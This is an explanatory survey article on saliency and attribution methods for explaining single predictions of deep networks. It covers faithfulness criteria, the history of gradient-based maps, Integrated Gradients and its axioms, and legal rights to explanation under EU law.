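# Saliency and attribution methods: do they show what a deep network uses?

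## What does it mean for an explanation of one prediction to be faithful?

Saliency and attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model, usually a deep neural network. Such a method takes one input, for example a photograph or a loan application, and gives each part a number for how much it mattered to the model's output. A clinician might use the numbers to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use them to trace a mistake. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers have proposed using attribution methods to draw up these notices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that uses like these need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it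 accurately represents the model's behaviour for the given input. Researchers broadly accept this definition but disagree about how to make it precise.

### Scores, features and baselines

A neural-network classifier assigns an input to one of several classes by passing it through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic, to fit the outputs to the labels on a large set of examples as closely as possible. The last layer gives each class a score, or logit, and a higher score means stronger support for that class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

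The probability of a class can change even when its score does not. Suppose a network with only two classes, dog and cat, gives a photograph scores of 5 for dog and 3 for cat. The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. If an edit lowers the cat score to 1 and leaves the dog score at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for using scores rather than probabilities to generate images typical of a class, and they computed some of the first saliency maps from the same scores.

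Features are the parts of the input that receive a number, such as pixels or larger patches in a photograph, words in a text, or columns like age and income in a table. An attribution is the whole list of numbers for one prediction. For an image, software usually draws this list as a saliency map, which is a heat map over the pixels.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent. A network needs a value in every input position, so an absent feature's value has to be replaced with another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common replacements: zeros, the average of the data, a draw from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. For loan refusals, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline. A method with a baseline takes the difference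 between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, and divides it among the features. If the features' shares add up exactly to that difference, the attribution satisfies completeness.

An attribution is a local explanation, which means it describes the model's behaviour at or near one input. A global explanation describes what the model does across all inputs, or how it works inside. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warns against taking a saliency map for more than a local explanation, because changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, aims only at local faithfulness, meaning accuracy in a neighbourhood of that input. The neighbourhood has to be stated because an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood can fail badly in another, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves.

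### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge will then make a decision with legal consequences based on reasoning that never took place. An explanation that looked like nonsense would do less harm, because the judge would ignore it.

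If people make better decisions with an explanation, that shows it is useful but leaves open whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg constructed an example in which a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more persuasive than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the correct answers more often and their performance improves. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

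They also rejected human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels of the "right" evidence have a related problem, because they mark what a model should rely on, and an explanation must also account for wrong predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass a strict test of faithfulness, because an explanation compresses the model's reasoning and so loses information. For some inputs, it will therefore deviate from what the model did. They proposed judging how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

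### What a model "uses"

Their definition uses the phrase "reasoning process", which is ambiguous even for a linear model. Suppose the output is f = 3a − 2b and the input is a = 1, b = 4, so that f = 3 − 8 = −5.

Consider a model that computes f = 3a − 2b, with inputs a = 1 and b = 4, so that its output is −5. The sensitivity of f to each feature is how much f changes when that feature increases by one unit. These sensitivities are the partial derivatives of f, which are 3 for a and −2 for b, so a matters more by this measure. We can also measure how much each feature contributed to the output, compared with a baseline of zero for both. Feature a contributed 3 × 1 = 3 and b contributed −2 × 4 = −8, so b matters more by this second measure. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

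| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution, baseline a = 0, b = 0 | Contribution, baseline a = 0, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 4 | −2 | −8 | 2 |

The last column uses a different baseline, which treats 5 as the normal value of b. A value of 4 is then low and pushes the output up, so the contribution of b changes from negative to positive. Both pairs of contributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the output minus the baseline output. The first pair, 3 and −8, adds up to −5 − 0 = −5, and the second, 3 and 2, adds up to −5 − (−10) = 5.

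Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, made the same point with money. In their example an investor puts $100,000 into a fund that multiplies it by 1.05 and $1,000 into one that multiplies it by 10. An investor who is deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, which favour the small fund. To account for the final $115,000 one needs the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, which favour the large one. (Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global" attributions. Both are local explanations in the sense defined above.)

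"What the model uses" can mean how the output responds to small changes near the input, or how it changes when a feature is removed. In a linear model, removing a feature changes the output by that feature's contribution. Removal is harder to interpret in a deep network because features interact. For example, a classifier might call a film review negative if it contains either "dreadful" or "awful". If a review contains both, deleting "dreadful" doesn't change the verdict, and neither does deleting everything else. The word is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary, so whether the model "uses" it depends on which deletion is meant. Researchers measure the effect of deleting the word as comprehensiveness and the effect of deleting everything else as sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

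A faithful explanation can also mean one that correctly identifies the internal computation that produced the output. Changing the input and observing the output can't test this, because networks with different internal computations can give the same output for every input. For example, two networks might both compute 3a − 2b by adding the values of two hidden units. The hidden units compute 3a and −2b in the first network, and a − b and 2a − b in the second. At a = 1, b = 4, the hidden values are 3 and −8 in the first network and −3 and −2 in the second, but both outputs are −5. Since the outputs also agree for every other input, the two networks have identical sensitivities, and every possible removal has the same effect on both.

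Some attribution methods give the same attributions to networks that compute the same function, a property that Sarpong and Commey define as implementation invariance. The methods' designers regard this as a virtue, but it also means that a map cannot show which of two such networks produced it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that methods without this property can give different attributions to two functionally equivalent networks. Their maps still don't describe the computation, because an attribution has one number for input a and one for input b, but none for an intermediate quantity like a − b.

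Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They reported this assumption without defending it. If "reasoning process" means internal computation, the two small networks are a counterexample. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, distinguishes salience mapping, which summarises how outputs depend on inputs, from finding out what individual neurons do.

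A single map cannot serve for all of these meanings at once. To show both sensitivity and contribution in the linear model, one number for b would have to be both −2 and −8. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy formal versions of both notions, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that explanations of the two kinds should be compared separately.

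Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that a list of numbers is not a definite claim, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, as faithfulness requires. A reader may take the numbers as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the few features that matter, and each reading calls for a different test. On their view, the purpose of the explanation must determine which reading applies. The argument is persuasive for tests that alter the input and observe the output, which are the only tests their formal framework covers. An account based on internal computation would be a rival definition of faithfulness, and choosing a purpose does not make the evidence from outputs any more informative about faithfulness in that sense.

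*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution's numbers must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. In the linear example, the list 3, −8 predicts exactly how far the output will fall when either feature drops to zero, but it is wrong by 6 as a prediction of what happens when b rises by one. Even an attribution that predicts correctly near one input may tell a user little about the function as a whole. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reports proofs of this for functions about which the user can assume little.

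### The missing ground truth

Researchers evaluate most machine learning methods by comparing their output with known correct answers, the ground truth, but for attributions there is usually none. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, an image network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two attribution methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while a third highlighted only the area of the book. Most people would call the third map wrong, but the network may have relied on the book, in which case the map is right and the classifier is poor. Ancona and colleagues observed that it is hard to tell an attribution method's errors from the model's.

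Human annotation does not help to establish faithfulness, because it supplies a different ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. An annotator can outline the greyhound, but faithfulness depends only on the features that influence the prediction, which may include the book. To find those features, one would remove each part of the photograph and record how the prediction changes, but the removed pixels must be replaced with something. The replacement may create an off-distribution input, an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to that image may reveal little about how it handled the original.

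Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the problem by using artificial data, from which they can remove a part cleanly. They define a part's true importance as how much the model's output falls when that part is removed. This gives a ground truth for one meaning of "uses". For f = 3a − 2b it gives 3 and −8, so it would count a correct list of sensitivities, 3 and −2, as an error.

Some benchmarks for linear models instead treat the coefficients, here 3 and −2, as the truth. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that the coefficients are the same for every input, whereas a local explanation ought to depend on the input it explains. Neural networks lack even this disputed standard because they have no single coefficient per feature. Researchers have developed many substitutes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that identified more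 than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

### "Why dog?" and "why dog and not cat?"

Even after removal is defined, there is still a choice of which output to measure. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) classifies saliency maps by the question a user wants answered. It distinguishes pointwise questions ("why dog?") from contrastive ones ("why dog and not cat?"), and questions about a narrow class ("why husky?") from questions about a broad group ("why dog?"). Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. A user who sees the fur highlighted without knowing which question the map answers may draw the wrong conclusion, even if the map is correct for that question.

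Elisha and colleagues argue that the common metrics test only pointwise faithfulness. In the deletion test, for example, an evaluator blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output for the predicted class falls. If "husky" drops from 90% to 30%, the result is the same whether the lost probability went to "shih-tzu" or to "snowmobile". The criticism is sound, but when the test uses probabilities, the score already depends on the other classes through the softmax. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports a method that explains the softmax output because it indicates why the network chose one class over the others. The deletion test still doesn't compare the predicted class with a particular rival.

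Elisha and colleagues devised four metrics. One compares two rival classes, using a map that explains why the network favours one over the other. The evaluator blacks out the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest, then 20%, up to 90%, and records at each step how far the rival's probability exceeds that of the favoured class. The other three metrics apply similar steps to groups of classes.

Elisha and colleagues tried ten combinations of explanation method and network type on four image networks and three datasets, and some rankings depended on the question. Two of the methods were Integrated Gradients, which averages sensitivities on the way from a baseline to the input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. With the network ResNet-50 on photographs from the COCO dataset, Integrated Gradients did better on the ordinary deletion test (18.22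 against 20.19, where lower is better), but SHAP did better on the contrast between two classes (16.10 against 13.48, where higher is better). The comparison is suggestive at most, because the researchers first adapted some methods, including SHAP, to the contrastive questions, and the adaptation may account for part of the change. Three of the four researchers had also helped to invent Iterated Integrated Attributions, the method that came first on all four new metrics.

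## Why did research turn from whole networks to single predictions?

Early attempts to see inside deep networks aimed at global explanation. Researchers could already inspect a network's first layer by drawing each unit's weights as an image, because those weights multiply the pixels directly. In networks trained on photographs, these images often look like edge detectors. A unit in the second or third layer takes its input from other units, so its weights don't form a picture.

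### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to show what a unit in any layer computes. (The "features" of the title are patterns that hidden units respond to, not parts of the input.) They considered collecting the training images that activate a unit most strongly. But it was unclear how many images to keep, what the images had in common, and which part of each had mattered. They therefore searched for an artificial image instead, a technique they called activation maximisation:

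x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the total input that the chosen unit receives when the network processes image x. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing it at ρ stops the search from raising h merely by making the pixels more extreme. The search starts from random pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step it computes how h changes with each pixel, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises h, and rescales the image to length ρ. The search stops when h has almost stopped rising.

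Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of nature photographs. They ran nine searches per unit from different random starts, and most arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a function as complicated as a third-layer unit's could have many separate peaks. When fed back into the network, each pattern mostly activated the unit it came from and not the others.

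Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that such a picture gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave its response intact. They studied a much larger network, which had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. For a given filter, they found the nine strongest responses in a set of photographs that the network had not trained on. For each of these responses, they set all others in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. The resulting image, a deconvolutional visualisation, shows the pattern in the photograph that caused the response.

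Zeiler and Fergus found filters for corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varying poses in the fifth. One fifth-layer filter responded strongly to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the visualisations showed that it was responding to grass in the background. They also applied the method to the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition and saw that its first two layers were losing information. They narrowed the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and classification improved.

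Each of these pictures comes from one photograph, but the nine together show what the filter detects, so the aim is still global. We can know what a filter detects without knowing what a particular prediction depends on. In one photograph of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer came from a filter for text. But Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of the photograph with a grey square and found that the output changed most when the square covered the wheel.

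### Explaining one classification

The single-prediction approach had started outside deep learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) complained that existing methods took an "ensemble view", with one list of important features for the whole dataset. They wrote that only decision trees explained individual classifications, although they also cited two 2008 research efforts that measured how a single prediction changed when features were left out. They proposed computing the gradient of the class probability at the input, which shows how sensitive that probability is to each feature.

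One of their examples shows why a global list can mislead. They trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, *setosa* and *virginica*, grouped as one class. *Versicolor* petals are larger than those of *setosa* and smaller than those of *virginica*, so larger petals make a *setosa* look more like a *versicolor* and a *virginica* less like one. Averaging the two effects partly cancels them, and petal size seems less important than it is for either flower.

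Baehrens and colleagues found a more consequential case in drug discovery. They described 6,512 chemical compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a model on 2,000 of them to predict which cause mutations in DNA, and computed gradients for the remaining 4,512. The epoxide substructure generally makes a compound mutagenic, and the gradient for epoxides was positive in almost all non-steroid compounds that contained one, but slightly negative in almost all such steroids. Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids. The model had evidently learned this exception from the data, and a chemist relying only on the global trend would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a steroid.

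The agreement with chemistry is mainly evidence about the model, because the gradients would have correctly measured the model's sensitivity to each feature even if it had learned bad chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanations follow the model and not the truth. They also identified a weakness in the method, which is that the gradient is zero for every feature at the centre of a cluster of examples, where the class probability peaks. This includes the features that define the cluster.

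### A picture of a class and a map of a photograph

Simonyan and colleagues brought the two approaches together in 2013. Their first technique applies activation maximisation to the score of a class, for example "dalmatian". It searches for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score and λ sets the penalty on large pixel values. The search begins with a blank image, and its result doesn't depend on any photograph. Several aspects of the class's appearance can turn up in the same picture. The second technique takes an actual photograph and produces a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel of that photograph.

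Both techniques use the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels. The class picture uses it repeatedly to change the image, while the saliency map uses it once without changing the image. Simonyan and colleagues noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to other classifiers. They also showed that a deconvolutional visualisation is nearly the same calculation but treats one type of layer differently.

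Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps on locating objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. An entry could make five guesses for each photograph, each with a class and a box around the object, and the photograph counted as an error if no guess was right. To turn a map into a box, they took the top 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels. Their error rate was 46.4%, using only class labels for training, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from photographs with the boxes already marked. Their own entry from the year before, which had also learned from marked boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%.

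This was a good result for a method that nobody had trained to find objects, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. As with the greyhound and the book, the network may rely on something other than the object. If it recognised cows by the grass behind them, a faithful map would miss the cow and score worse than an unfaithful map that always highlighted the most prominent object. Some of the success in finding whole objects is also due to the colour segmentation, which the researchers added because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They presented localisation as an application of the maps, not as a test of faithfulness, though they expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object.

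### Brevity and cost

Ali Abdalla's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (The Gradient, 2021) reflects this narrowing to single predictions. It treats interpretation as finding which parts of an image led to a prediction, and all seven methods it covers explain one prediction at a time. Lipton had suggested a reason in 2016. He wrote that the full mapping a network has learned may be hard to describe briefly, so some researchers explain what the network depends on locally.

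A local linear approximation is simpler than the network, since it needs only one coefficient per input value, but that can still be a lot of numbers. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, and people can take in that many numbers only because software draws them as a heat map. Lipton argued that linear models with enough inputs are not intrinsically interpretable either. A saliency map is also no more compact than a class picture, since both are single images. The map is easier to use because it is meant to cover only one photograph, whereas a picture that gets a high score for "dalmatian" leaves open how the network arrives at a score for other images.

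Saliency maps are also quick to compute. Simonyan and colleagues needed one backward pass through the network for each map, while activation maximisation needs one for every step of its search. Computing time varies just as much among local methods. Abdalla points out that masking 100 regions of an image in turn takes 100 times as long as a prediction. Speed helps to explain why gradient maps in particular became popular. It explains the turn to single predictions less well, because researchers went on to develop slower local methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which takes many backward passes per map.

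### Reasons for people affected by a decision

Many users are dealing with a single case. Baehrens and colleagues were thinking of chemists deciding how to modify a particular compound. Abdalla lists developers looking for faults, users deciding whether to trust a model, and regulations such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind them. Legal scholars disagree about how far this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, part of its preamble, and that the articles are more technical and seemingly more limited.

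The EU's highest court has since read the articles broadly. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and the explanation must enable them to understand and challenge it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit decisions* reports that handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this standard. The explanation must make clear which personal data the company used and how, and it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.

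An attribution supplies only some of this. It might show that a low income counted heavily against the customer without showing what income would have been enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate attribution fails as an explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. Lipton raised the opposite worry while the European rules were still new, asking how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

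The EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on systems that Annex III lists as high-risk, such as those used in employment or education. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the article, according to its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

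Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The right depends on that classification, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

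The GDPR plausibly helped sustain interest in explaining single predictions, but it cannot have started the turn to them. The EU adopted it in 2016, years after Baehrens and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues had published their methods, and neither group gave legal duties as a motive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt whether a right to explanation under the GDPR would be effective, but that attention to the regulation's provisions encouraged discussion across disciplines about explaining AI decisions.

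### Explaining a model from outside

Some local methods work without access to a model's weights, which helps when another company owns the model or when an auditor has to compare different kinds of models. Masking regions of an image, for example, requires only running the model. According to Lipton, one advantage of explaining a model after the fact is that nobody has to give up predictive performance for a simpler model.

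Baehrens and colleagues showed that a classifier's predictions can be explained using only the labels it outputs. They fitted a surrogate model to the labels and computed the surrogate's gradients. They tried this on a classifier that distinguished handwritten twos from eights, and the surrogate gave a different label for only 2% of the test digits. The drawback is that two classifiers that give the same label to every input receive exactly the same explanation, even if one assigns a digit's label a probability near 1 and the other a probability just above one half.

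This motive applies to masking and surrogates, but not to the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which require the network's weights for the backward pass. Researchers who computed those maps could also have studied the hidden units.

### What a local map leaves out

A person who has seen a linear model's coefficients knows how the model will treat the next case. A saliency map can't be relied on in this way because, as Lipton warned, changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. He gave no experiment, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A model that outputs the larger of two inputs, f = max(a, b), responds only to a when a = 1.01 and b = 1, so the sensitivities are 1 for a and 0 for b. If a falls to 0.99, the output barely changes, from 1.01 to 1, but the sensitivities become 0 and 1. Convolutional networks contain many operations like this.

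Researchers can try to build a global explanation by collecting local ones. Baehrens and colleagues ranked their 142 substructures by average gradient over the 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with an average rank of 19 for the group, so in this case the averages recovered real knowledge about the whole domain. But the averages don't show that steroids are an exception. To find an exception like that, a researcher has to know which group of inputs to examine separately.

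Maps of the input are also less useful for the kind of repair that Zeiler and Fergus made. They found the earlier network's fault by looking at the filters in its first two layers, and a heat map over a photograph does not show filters.

### Work on whole networks continued

Research never turned entirely to single predictions. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced two free tools for inspecting a trained network. One displays the activity of the network's units live as a person moves in front of a webcam. The other applies activation maximisation to every layer, with added constraints to make the images easier to recognise than those from earlier versions. In the same year Vedaldi, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 saliency maps, worked with Mahendran on reconstructing photographs from a network's internal activity. Lipton cites their finding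 that the original image could be recovered in detail even from the sixth layer.

A survey of this work, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), traces activation maximisation back to Erhan and colleagues. Other researchers went on to study how units combine into circuits and how networks represent concepts that people can name.

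## How do gradient-based methods assign importance?

In a linear model, each weight shows how much the score changes when its feature changes. Gradient-based methods extend this idea to deep networks by treating the network as linear near one input. If S is the score of a class and x⁰ is the photograph to explain, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score of a slightly different image x as

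S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the partial derivative of S with respect to pixel i, calculated at x⁰. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used the sizes of the derivatives as their saliency map. Most later methods in this family multiply, average or alter the same derivatives to correct some defect of the plain map.

### The plain gradient map

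Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, the same method it uses to find weight adjustments during training. The procedure starts at the class score and works back to the pixels, applying the chain rule at each layer. Where the network multiplied by a weight, the backward pass multiplies by the same weight. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The backward signal therefore passes through a ReLU unchanged if z was positive and stops if z was negative.

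Each pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest. Dropping the sign makes sense for many photographs, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad*. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower it, but the ball's pixels matter in both cases. Without the sign, however, the map no longer shows whether a pixel is evidence for the class or against it.

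The approximation is accurate only for small changes. For example, the score S = x² has a derivative of 6 at x = 3. For x = 3.1, the approximation predicts 9.6, and the true score is 9.61. For x = 0, it predicts −9, and the true score is 0. A gradient map therefore measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and it doesn't show what would happen to the score if an object disappeared from the photograph.

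### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input aims at contributions. It multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient times input is a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero. Setting x = 0 in the expansion above and rearranging gives Σᵢ wᵢx⁰ᵢ ≈ S(x⁰) − S(0), so the attributions approximately satisfy completeness. They satisfy it exactly in a linear model, but the approximation can be poor in a deep network, where the all-zero input is usually far from the photograph. For S = x² at x = 3, gradient times input gives 18, although the score is only 9 higher than at zero.

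Researchers first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to make maps sharper, according to Ancona and colleagues. Smilkov and colleagues note that the sharpness may come from the image, because an edge between black and white there can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. They add that a pixel with value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognised the ball correctly.

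### Saturation and integrated gradients

A more basic defect affects both the plain gradient and gradient times input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At the baseline x = 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and f is 0. As x rises to 1, f rises to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect on the output, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods give no importance to the only input, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Baehrens and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2009, when their gradients vanished at the centre of a cluster.

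Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

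Integrated Gradients also handles redundant evidence, as in the film review that contained both "dreadful" and "awful". Let a be 1 if "dreadful" is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for "awful". Let the score for "negative" be 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), so that either word is enough for a score of 1. When both words are present, both gradients are 0, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of a = b = 0 gives each word ½.

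Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the single-input example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 points it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't.

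### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms because they found no experimental test that could separate an attribution method's errors from the model's, or from the effects of off-distribution inputs. Integrated Gradients satisfies three main axioms:

- **Completeness**: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.
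- **Sensitivity**: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Completeness guarantees this, because no other feature could account for the change. (The name is unfortunate, since the plain gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense and violates the axiom.)
- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, because Integrated Gradients uses only the gradients of that function.

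Many other methods satisfy these axioms, including any that averages the gradient along a different path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which covers methods that also meet two other conditions. The first is linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The second is that any feature the network's output doesn't depend on must get zero attribution. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

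The choice of path can change the attributions. Suppose f = min(a, b), the baseline is a = b = 0 and the input is a = 1, b = 3. Along the straight line, a is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire change of 1. Averaging over the two paths that change one feature at a time gives each feature ½, its Shapley value from game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that the uniqueness proofs in general depend on their assumptions, because each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Researchers later proved that satisfying completeness also leaves much about a model's behaviour undetermined.

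Some practical evidence supports the method. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. When the researchers examined the architecture, they found a flaw that explained this result. The network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it couldn't tell those atoms apart.

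### Choosing a baseline

The attribution from Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0.5 reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.5, and a baseline of 1 reduces it to 0. Each value correctly accounts for the change in output from its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, it would leave traces of the microscope in the map of an elephant. The researchers suggest a black image for photographs. For text, they suggest replacing the vector of numbers that represents each word with zeros. This is not a valid input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small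 vectors.

With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black ball again receives no importance. An image of random noise also lacks objects and could serve as the baseline, but Sundararajan and colleagues preferred black partly because it may give cleaner pictures. Cleaner pictures can make an attribution look more plausible, but they don't show that it is faithful to the network. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison because a user without a ground truth has no criterion for choosing the baseline.

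### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs often look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the network might depend on those pixels, but they suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy that a person could not tell from the original, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives changed a great deal, although the network classified every image correctly.

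SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + eₖ)

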